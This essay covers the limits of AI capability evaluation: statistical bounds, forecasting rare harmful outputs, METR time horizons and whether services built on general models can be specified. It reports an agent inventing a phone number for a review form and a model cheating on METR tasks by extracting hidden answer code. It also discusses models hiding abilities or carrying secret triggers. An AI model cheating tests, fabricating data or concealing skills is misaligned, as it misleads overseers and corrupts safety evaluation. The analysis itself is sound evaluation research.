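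In their own experiment, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store, which meant signing the app, publishing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and getting through review. It succeeded with one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some login details. It also invented a phone number for the review form. Developing the app cost $25, and the agent spent another $975 checking whether Apple had finished the review.

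Kapoor and colleagues say that such tests reveal the "upper bound" of what agents can do, meaning the best result under favourable conditions. Anyone trying to rule out a skill should treat that result as a lower bound, because another team might do better. One success would refute the claim that a model can't publish an app. A failure would be stronger evidence that the model lacks a skill than a low benchmark score if the researchers had spent heavily and removed incidental obstacles, but it would still be a single attempt. Kapoor and colleagues accept that one success shows little about reliability, and they recommend reporting success rates for a given budget where possible.

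### Safety margins

Evaluators may miss something, so they can have precautions begin at a capability level below the one they consider dangerous. Davidson and colleagues call this gap a "safety buffer" and suggest making it large enough to allow for improvements after training.

Suppose a model would be dangerous if it could solve 50% of a set of tasks, the evaluators' best effort gets it to 30%, and scores rise by 10 points for every tenfold increase in training computation. A new technique that helped as much as 5 times the training computation would add 7 points, and one equivalent to 20 times would add 13, so either would leave the model below 50%. Two techniques equivalent to 20 times each would add 26 points if their gains multiplied fully. That would exceed the 20-point margin and bring the model to 56%.

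This calculation works only if improvements are gradual. GPT-4 Turbo scored 66 points above Meta's figure with a single attempt in Naptime, far more than a 20-point margin would cover. A margin protects better against a new technique than against a badly designed test, which evaluators have to fix directly.

Barnett and Thiergart raise a related objection to policies that watch for milder skills as a warning that dangerous ones are coming. The two may appear closer together than expected, or at the same time. A better elicitation method could raise both at once, and then the warning would come too late.

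### What a bounded claim should contain

According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a claim about a model's capabilities that doesn't describe the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". "The model can't hack" is therefore not a usable limit. A usable one describes the model, the people it is meant to guard against, what the evaluators tried and what they left out. OpenAI's finding on hacking could take this form:

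| Part of the claim | gpt-oss and hacking |
|---|---|
| Model | gpt-oss-120b, in a version saved shortly before release |
| Attacker | A skilled team with up to several million dollars of computing time, unable to train such a model from scratch |
| Methods | Reinforcement learning on 264 challenges with a command line and browser, fine-tuning on successful solutions, and repeated attempts |
| Result | Below o3 on every test, and no simulated network solved without hints |
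| Left out | Complex scaffolding and training on real, previously unknown flaws |

This covers much less than "can't", but readers can check each line against the situation that worries them. Someone concerned about a small criminal group could take some comfort from it, but it doesn't cover a government with a large budget and its own collection of software flaws.

A claim like this also needs a date, a safety margin and a list of events that would call for a new test, such as a published technique that greatly improves similar models or a leaked collection of documents on the subject. If a retest goes badly, a developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can restrict access, but one that has released them for anyone to download can only warn people.

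## What a finite set of tests can certify

In OpenAI's worst-case test, gpt-oss solved none of five simulated networks without hints. Even if the test brought out the model's full skill, five networks is a small sample. A model that solves 45% of such networks would still fail five in a row about one time in twenty (0.55^5).

### No successes in n trials

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p each time somebody tries, and testers try n times without seeing a success. The chance of that is (1 − p)^n. If we rule out any p that would make such a run less than 5% likely, the highest p left is the one that solves this equation:

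```
(1 − p)^n  =  0.05        which gives, for n above about 30,        p  ≈  3 / n
```

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call the result a 95% upper limit.

| Failures in a row | Highest success rate still allowed | Successes at that rate in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 450,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
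| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Three hundred failures sound like strong evidence that a model can't do something, but they are compatible with 10,000 successes in a million uses.

The rule holds for any model, however it works inside, as long as the trials are independent and come from the same source as the later uses. Both conditions often fail. If 300 test questions are ten questions in 30 wordings each, and the model gets either all the wordings of a question right or all of them wrong, there have been only ten independent trials and the limit is 26%.

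The limit also applies only to the average success rate over the prompts that testers sampled, not to the success rate of the best prompt. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 works every time and the rest never do. The average success rate is 0.01%, and a test of 300 random prompts has a 97% chance of finding no successes. The testers would then be correct to claim that the average rate is below 1%, but an attacker who finds the prompt that works can succeed every time.

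### Many environments at once

People use a general model in many settings, and a good average can hide a bad result in one of them. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) worked out how many tests it takes to cover them all. They start with a family of tasks, each with its own source of questions and way of marking answers. They define a capability as any function of how the model responds across the whole family, such as the list of its error rates on every task or its error rate on the worst task. The evaluator may choose each question in light of earlier answers, but can't look inside the model.

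Suppose there are m environments and the evaluator wants the error rate in each to within ε. Wu and colleagues prove that, if the environments have nothing in common, any method needs a number of queries of at least the order of

```
m / ε²
```

For 1,000 environments and a precision of 5 percentage points, the number of tests needed is 1,000 / 0.0025, or 400,000, leaving aside a constant factor. The proof treats the model as m coins, one for each environment, each slightly biased towards heads or tails. It takes roughly 1/ε² flips to tell which way one coin is biased, where ε is the precision, and those flips give no information about the other coins. Asking only about the worst environment doesn't reduce the number of tests, because any environment might be the worst.

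Most real environments have something in common, which can save a great deal of testing. Suppose a complaint sorter serves two companies. At the first, 80% of complaints concern billing and 20% concern delivery, while the second has the opposite mix. A tester can evaluate the sorter for both companies with one test set containing equal numbers of each type. If the sorter gets 2% of billing complaints and 10% of delivery complaints wrong, its error rate is 3.6% at the first company (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10) and 8.4% at the second. The same test set works for any company with a mix in between.

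Wu and colleagues measure the overlap with a number V, the "χ²-radius", which is small when one test distribution resembles every environment. They give a method that needs a number of queries of the order of

```
(1 + V) × log(m / δ) / ε²
```

where δ is the chance of error the evaluator will accept. In the complaints example V is 0.36. With 1,000 companies whose mixes all fall between those two, and δ at 5%, the formula gives about 5,400 queries, again leaving aside a constant. When the environments share nothing, V rises to m − 1 and the saving disappears.

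The paper also extends the method to infinitely many environments by using a finite number of them to represent their neighbours. In every version, though, Wu and colleagues assume that the evaluator knows the whole family of tasks beforehand. The complaint sorter's owner may well know it. The developer of a general model usually doesn't, and the disputed premise in the argument about open-ended models is that nobody can name all the tasks in advance.

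### Claims about every case

Sometimes an average isn't enough. A bank might want to know that a model adds correctly every time, and a developer might want to know that no prompt will produce a dangerous answer. Wu and colleagues prove that testing a model from outside can't guarantee such claims unless the evaluator can assume something about how the model works.

The proof compares a model that never makes a mistake with one that is identical except on a block of consecutive inputs, where it is always wrong. The evaluator doesn't know where the block is. If there are N possible inputs, W of them in the block, and the evaluator tests T inputs, the chance that at least one test falls in the block is at most T × W / N.

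If inputs are 40 binary digits long, N is about 1.1 trillion. If the block contains 1,001 of these inputs, an evaluator who asks 100 million questions has at most a 9% chance of finding an error. The rest of the time, the evaluator sees 100 million correct answers and cannot tell which model produced them.

If the questions were chosen at random, the same 100 million correct answers show that the average error rate is below about 3 in 100 million. But that still allows about 33,000 errors among 1.1 trillion inputs, and the evaluator can't tell whether there are 33,000 or none.

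Limiting the size of the model doesn't help much, because a faulty model is barely more complicated than a correct one. It only has to check whether the input falls within a certain range. An evaluator can ask more questions than it would take to specify the model completely and still miss the fault. The same argument applies to upper limits on what a model can do, since a model that fails every tested prompt may succeed on an untested block of them. Password-locked models are a practical example.

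By the theorem, no test works for every possible model of a given size, but real models may be easier to test than the worst case. Wu and colleagues give an example of an easy class. Suppose an evaluator knows that a program computes the parity of some subset of its input digits, but not which subset. A program that uses the wrong subset gives a wrong answer on exactly half of all inputs, so 20 random tests would miss the error less than once in a million times.

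A trained model probably falls between the two. If it adds by a general method, a flaw in the method should show up in many sums, perhaps in all those with a long run of carries, and testers can look for such patterns. If it has memorised exceptions, or somebody has trained in a secret trigger, its behaviour could be close to the hidden block. Wu and colleagues expect similar impossibility results for transformers, but they prove theirs only for simple logical circuits. The theorem also doesn't apply to an evaluator who can read the weights. Engineers avoid the same problem with a calculator by examining its internal workings.

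### Forecasting rare outputs

Even when a model refuses every prompt in a test, a count of refusals leaves out useful information, because one refusal may have been nearly certain and another a close call. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, use this information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to estimate what will happen when far more people use a model than took part in testing it.

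They define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that one answer to it shows the behaviour in question. Testers can estimate it by sampling many answers, or for a specific answer by reading the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens. They then rank the prompts and look at how the highest probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases. The method resembles the way engineers estimate a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river records. It converts each probability p into a score and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores:

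```
score     =  −log( −log p )
log(1/n)  =  a × score + b
```

Here n is the number of prompts among which one would expect to find a score that high. In practical terms, the number of zeros in the odds shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts rises tenfold. With invented figures and a factor of two, the forecast would look like this:

| Number of prompts | Chance that the best one works | Source |
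|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

A test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would almost certainly find nothing here. But according to the forecast, 100,000 such prompts will probably include one that works about a tenth of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 prompts for each substance, and measured the probability that each of four Claude models would give a particular harmful answer to each prompt. They fitted the line to 100, 500 or 1,000 prompts and forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

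The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If the 72% covers the same forecasts as this average, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, though, so the average absolute error stayed below 0.02. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

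A specific sentence is a poor stand-in for harmful help in general, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and looked for a telltale keyword anywhere in them. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, and 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the best prompt would work more than half the time. This is encouraging, but it required at least a million answers.

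For a budgeted claim about capability, this improves on the 3/n rule because it estimates how well the best of 100,000 prompts will work, whereas the rule gives only an average. However, those prompts have to come from the same source as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues didn't study people who change their prompts in response to the model's answers, which is what a serious attacker does. Their forecasts also covered at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the test. Popular models receive billions of requests a day, so a developer would have to extrapolate much further than anyone has checked.

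### What the evaluator can tell apart

All these methods assume that the evaluator recognises every success. If a scorer notices only half of a model's successes, 300 recorded failures are consistent with a true success rate of up to 2% instead of 1%. Mahran (2026) builds a general theory around this weakness in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, and argues that an evaluator can certify only distinctions it can draw itself.

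In Mahran's worked example, each item is a solution to a problem, with valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9. The judge reads only the final answer. It sends each of the 20 possible items to the model under test and accepts any reply with the same final answer as the item it sent.

| Model | What it can tell apart | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| B | Reasoning and answers | Passes |
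| B′ | Answers only | Passes |
| D | Answers only, but mistakes 8 for 3 | Fails |
| D′ | Reasoning and answers, but mistakes 8 for 3 | Fails |

Model B can tell good reasoning from bad and model B′ can't, but they get identical test results. A pass therefore shows that a model distinguishes at least as much as the judge does, but not how much more. Harder problems wouldn't help as long as the judge reads only the answers. A second judge who reads the reasoning would let B demonstrate its ability, if B cooperates. But B could hide the ability by replying exactly as B′ would, and then no test of their replies could tell the two apart.

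Mahran concludes that a safety case based only on a model's behaviour has to assume that the model cooperates. The logic is sound, but the theory shows only that perfect concealment is possible. To achieve it, the model would have to know how a weaker model behaves and imitate it without error. The theory also assumes that models and judges either see a difference or don't, with nothing in between. It concerns what a model can distinguish, which is necessary for doing a task but not sufficient. Fine-tuning falls outside the main result because it changes the model, so the theory is consistent with Greenblatt and colleagues' success in unlocking hidden skills this way.

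The point about judges matters even when no model is hiding anything. A program that checks whether code passes its tests will give the same mark to an honest solution and to one that reads the tests. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June 2026.

### METR's time horizons

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR pays professionals to do a set of software tasks and records how long they take, then has the model attempt each task six times. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

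The curve can only show where success drops off if the model fails some of the tasks. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs both easy tasks that a model solves and hard ones that it doesn't to bracket the model's ability. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could solve some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR now warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

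METR (2026) then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which tried to cheat more often than any public model METR had run with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
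| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most, and the resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. Counting those attempts as failures may be too harsh, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged that the model wasn't far beyond its rivals, but based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend.

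Other checks suggest that the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, the doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so an hour of human time is not a fixed unit of difficulty.

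Another set of tasks, which measures what models can do without a chain of thought, is also becoming too easy. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of them, so *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) could only place the model's time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour.

The obvious remedy is to add harder tasks, which METR did in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, the new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

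Longer tasks take more work to test because someone has to measure how long people take to complete them. Timing three people on a single 100-hour task uses 300 hours of skilled work, and METR already estimates the times for some tasks. Open-ended tasks also need human judges, so the result is limited by what the judges can recognise.

A horizon is also a weak guarantee of performance. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved a third of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks. By the 3/n rule, it takes about 300 successes in a row to show that a model succeeds 99% of the time at tasks of one length. METR's set has only about 230 tasks, from about 80 families of related tasks (METR, 2026).

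### Bounded claims that tests can support

The owner of a complaint sorter built on a general model could make several claims about it, and they would need very different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It insults the customer in fewer than 0.1% of replies to complaints like last year's | 3,000 random complaints from last year and no insults | Next year's complaints are different |
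| Its error rate at each of 1,000 client companies is known to within 5 points | Thousands of complaints if the companies receive similar kinds, hundreds of thousands if they don't | A new client joins |
| The best of 100,000 hostile prompts from a known source will work about 1% of the time | 1,000 prompts from that source, with the chance of success for each | The true figure is ten times higher, or attackers adapt |
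| No prompt will make it insult a customer | No number of tests from outside | A single prompt refutes it |

The first three claims specify where the prompts come from, so another team could check those claims by drawing new prompts from the same source. The last claim could still be true, but it would need other support, such as knowledge of how the model works or a filter that checks every reply.

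The owner can also keep collecting evidence once the sorter is in use. Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring the highest elicitation probability among real requests, which would show how close the system is to a bad output before one occurs. Using real requests also removes much of the doubt about whether the test prompts resemble actual use. If reviewers check 30,000 replies and find no insults, the limit falls to 0.01%, but it applies only to the version they checked, so the count restarts whenever the developer updates the weights.

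## Whether a service built on a general model can still be specified

The complaint sorter is a small example of a service, the kind of bounded component that Drexler proposed using to build advanced AI in his 2019 report. Some services would develop new ones, so no single agent would have to improve itself. The plan depends on developers being able to test each service before release and know roughly what it can't do. Models that learn from their prompts make both harder, though not equally.

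### Drexler's services

Drexler says a service delivers "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". His main example is translation, where the job ends once the system has translated the text it was given. A good translator might need to know a lot of history, chemistry and psychology, but Drexler argues that this knowledge doesn't widen the task. Developers don't need a formal definition of translation, because the training data, the scoring and the limits on computing time define the task implicitly.

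Drexler's report separates learning from competence. He imagines a brilliant scientist who can no longer form long-term memories. People would still call the scientist intelligent, because the competence remains. AI developers routinely make this separation when they train a system and then release a fixed version. They can collect experience from thousands of copies in use, train a better version centrally, test it and release that. The copy a customer uses doesn't have to learn, so it's the same system the developers tested.

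Drexler accepts that nobody can read how a neural network works, and that this may not change, but he argues that we can still infer a lot about what it can't do. A system can't supply information that was missing from both its training and its input. For example, nobody could derive a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language. Abilities far from the system's training task, such as steering a vehicle in the case of a translation system, will be "reliably absent". Unused abilities also use computation, so optimising for efficiency removes them. He calls these bounds fuzzy, but they would give an engineer an upper limit on a system's abilities based on how it was built, rather than on a failure to find prompts that reveal more.

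The translation systems of the time fit this description well. One Google system in the report handled 12 language pairs with 278 million parameters. GPT-3 has about 630 times as many, and OpenAI didn't train it specifically to translate.

### What in-context learning changes

The weights of a released language model can be as fixed as Drexler wanted, but they include some way of learning from text. When a model reads a hundred examples and then handles a new case, the same computation does the learning and the performing, so a developer can't complete the learning before release and ship only the competence. Drexler's distinction between learning and performing therefore doesn't hold within a single job, though it still holds for learning that lasts, since nothing the model learns carries over to the next job unless software stores it.

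The inference about absent abilities is weakened more. A web-sized corpus contains mathematical proofs and driving directions as well as translations, so few tasks are far from the training data. The developer also has little reason to remove skills that one service doesn't use, because it sells the same weights to other customers who want them. A service still can't do a task without the necessary information, but users can now supply that information in the prompt. Gemini, for example, could hardly translate Kalamang until somebody put Kalamang sentences in its prompt.

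*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) raised a version of this problem before GPT-2 came out. It argues that many services would need similar faculties, so merging them into one system would be more efficient. A system that could learn new tasks as quickly as people do would be better still, since nobody would have to keep retraining it. According to the essay, such a system is no longer a service, and this kind of learning "doesn't fit naturally into CAIS" (comprehensive AI services). The prediction about efficiency looks good now, but the conclusion is less secure, because Drexler, who proposed CAIS, defines a service by the task it performs for a client, and a company can give a general model just one task.

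In 2023 another critic illustrated the efficiency point with invented costs. If automating each task from scratch costs $1 trillion, and a general model costs $999 billion plus $1 billion to adapt it to each task, then ten tasks cost $10 trillion separately but about $1.01 trillion with the general model. The critic agreed with many parts of the report but thought its main omission was foundation models. The critic also expected specialised versions to survive because they cost less to run.

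When two services run on the same base model, separate specifications for them don't show how often both will fail together. Suppose one service translates contracts and another checks the translations, and each misses 1% of errors of some serious kind. If the misses are independent, an error gets past both one time in 10,000. If the services have the same blind spot because they share a model, it could be one time in 100.

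Drexler returned to the subject in 2023. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but one general technology was translating, summarising, writing code and answering medical questions. He didn't think this undermined his account, because companies adapt general models to particular jobs with fine-tuning and prompts. "General capabilities can support focused roles," he wrote. This is a fair description of how companies use these models, but it leaves open how much a role limits what a model will do when a customer's text calls for something else.

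### A translator made from a general model

Suppose a company sells English-to-German translation by putting a fixed instruction in front of whatever the customer submits. *Paying More Attention to Source Context* (2024) used one with the chat version of Llama 2. It begins "You are a machine translation system that translates sentences from English to German" and goes on to forbid additional comments. With M for the model, the service is:

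```
output  =  M( fixed instruction + customer's text )
```

A buyer might want the specification to cover the service's task, its performance, and everything a customer's text could make it do.

| Part of the specification | For the translation service | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | English text of up to 1,000 words in, German text with the same meaning out | A written description, sample translations and rules for marking |
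| Performance | Serious errors in fewer than 1% of sentences like last year's | 300 random sentences from last year with no serious error |
| Reach | Everything that any permitted text could make it output | Neither of the above |

In-context learning doesn't affect the description of the task. The performance claim also holds, as long as the model version, the instruction and the kind of text stay the same. The model may well learn something from each text it translates, such as how the writer uses a technical term, but it also does so during the test, so the score already includes the effect.

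The instruction belongs in the specification because it affects performance. *Prompting LLMs* (2025) found that general models often explained their translations or put them inside a longer text. Telling them to output only the translation greatly reduced this in most models, but Mixtral 8x7B still tended to write too much, and Qwen2 7B didn't have the problem even without the instruction. A company that replaces the model and keeps the instruction therefore has to test again.

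Reach is harder to specify because the model receives the customer's text in the same prompt as the company's instruction, and either can influence the output. Asked to translate "What is the boiling point of lead?" into German, a general model might answer with a temperature instead. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) reports this kind of mistake in a model with 4 billion parameters, although most of that model's serious failures were translations into the wrong language.

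Suppose a customer sends a translation service three pages of invented tax rules, ten worked cases, and an eleventh case without an answer. The service should translate all of it into German, but the model might solve the eleventh case instead, a task that nobody at the company anticipated.

The task and the performance don't rule this out. If an older translation system, trained only on pairs of sentences, happened to produce the same German as the new service for every sentence in the test, the two would have the same description and the same score. A buyer who saw only those couldn't tell them apart. Yet the new service might work out the tax, while the older one would probably just produce clumsy German. Even for the older system, the upper limit came from Drexler's inference about its training, not from the test score. The company gave up that inference when it switched to a general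 model.

### Specialised and distilled models

The company could restore some of that limit by using a narrower model. In distillation, developers train a small model on a larger one's answers, in this case a large set of translations. If the small model starts from random weights and sees only translations, the inference about absent abilities applies again. Rathi and Radford's experiments with medical text support the general idea. If the small model starts out as a general one, it may keep some of its other abilities, so someone would have to test for them.

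*Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024) tested a cheaper approach, which keeps the general model and teaches it to refuse requests outside its purpose. This worked across three families of models and a range of tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning did best when the training included a diverse set of irrelevant requests, and circuit breaking did quite well when the requests were less diverse. This may be all a company needs to handle customers who wander off the subject. But a model that refuses a request may still be able to fulfil it, as the password-locked models showed. Someone also has to think up the irrelevant requests, which is a milder version of the original problem of listing what a general model might do.

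Narrowing a model can make it less useful. Customers often want to say who a translation is for, and a translator trained only on sentence pairs couldn't use such instructions. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* found that, in models with 12 to 31 billion parameters, these instructions raised the score for how well a translation suited its purpose by 10.2 points and its overall rating by 2.6.

With small general models, the loss may be smaller, or there may even be a gain. Instructions raised the 4-billion-parameter model's suitability score by 11.4 points in Indonesian but lowered it by 10.4 in Javanese. The share of Javanese outputs that were in the wrong language or contained no translation rose by 38.5 points. A company offering Javanese on a model of that size would do better to leave the instructions out.

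Narrow models also cost more to maintain. A company with forty services would have to train, test and update forty models, an expense that general models were supposed to remove.

### Less context and no memory

A limit on input length would keep out the three pages of tax rules, but it would have to be tight, because Gemini's best prompt for translating into Kalamang was only about 800 tokens long. It also wouldn't stop the model from answering the question about lead.

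Short inputs also make translations worse. In "The train was full. It was also late," "it" should become "er" in German because the German word for train is masculine. A service that translates one sentence at a time processes the second sentence without the first, so it will often write "es". Contracts and manuals have the same problem over longer distances, since a term defined on page 2 has to be translated the same way on page 40.

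Clearing the context after every job is easier to accept. To prevent AI systems from colluding, Drexler similarly recommends using fixed copies without memory and giving each one only the information its task requires. For the translation service, clearing the context guarantees that one customer's text can't change another's translation, because the weights are fixed and nothing is stored. It doesn't limit the effect of a single long submission.

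The drawback is that the service repeats its mistakes. A law firm that changes "Kunde" (a shop's customer) to "Mandant" (a lawyer's client) on Monday will have to do it again on Tuesday, or send a list of preferred terms with every job. Drexler's central development offers a compromise, in which the company could collect corrections, add the good ones to the fixed instruction, run the tests again and release a new version. The specification stays valid for each version, but the law firm has to wait, and shops that use the same service won't want "Mandant". The company might then need separate versions for lawyers and shops, each with its own test.

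### Testing the service as well as the model

A score for the general model doesn't show how well the model keeps to a role. *OffTopicEval* (2025) gave models a specific purpose and measured how appropriately they accepted or refused users' queries.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Mistral, 24 billion parameters | 79.96% |
| Qwen-3, 235 billion parameters | 77.77% |
| GPT models | 62–73% |
| Phi models | 48–70% |
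| Gemma | 39.53% |
| Llama-3 | 23.84% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. Still, a model with about ten times as many parameters as the winner did slightly worse, so a buyer can't assume that a bigger model will make a better-behaved service. Extra prompting to keep models to their purpose substantially improved their refusals, which is another reason to test the exact service a customer will use. Such a test is fairly cheap and strengthens the performance claim, but it is weak evidence about reach, since a customer can send something unlike any query in the test.

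Testing the underlying model does bear on reach. Every prompt the service can send to M is also a prompt that somebody could send to M directly, so, with the same tools and settings:

```
best result any text can get from the service  ≤  best result any prompt can get from M
```

If evaluators have good evidence that M lacks a dangerous skill, even after fine-tuning, that evidence also applies to the translator and the complaint sorter. One expensive evaluation can cover every service that uses the same weights, which partly makes up for the faults those services share. Evaluators have to repeat it for a service that adds web search or other tools.

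The inequality is much less helpful when M does have the skill. The translation company can then switch to a weaker model and accept worse translations, or keep M and admit that its specification has no useful upper limit for that skill. The better choice depends on how the translations are used. In a restaurant menu, a strange output is a nuisance that a waiter will probably notice. An engineer whose software acts on the translations without a human check has a stronger reason to accept the weaker model.
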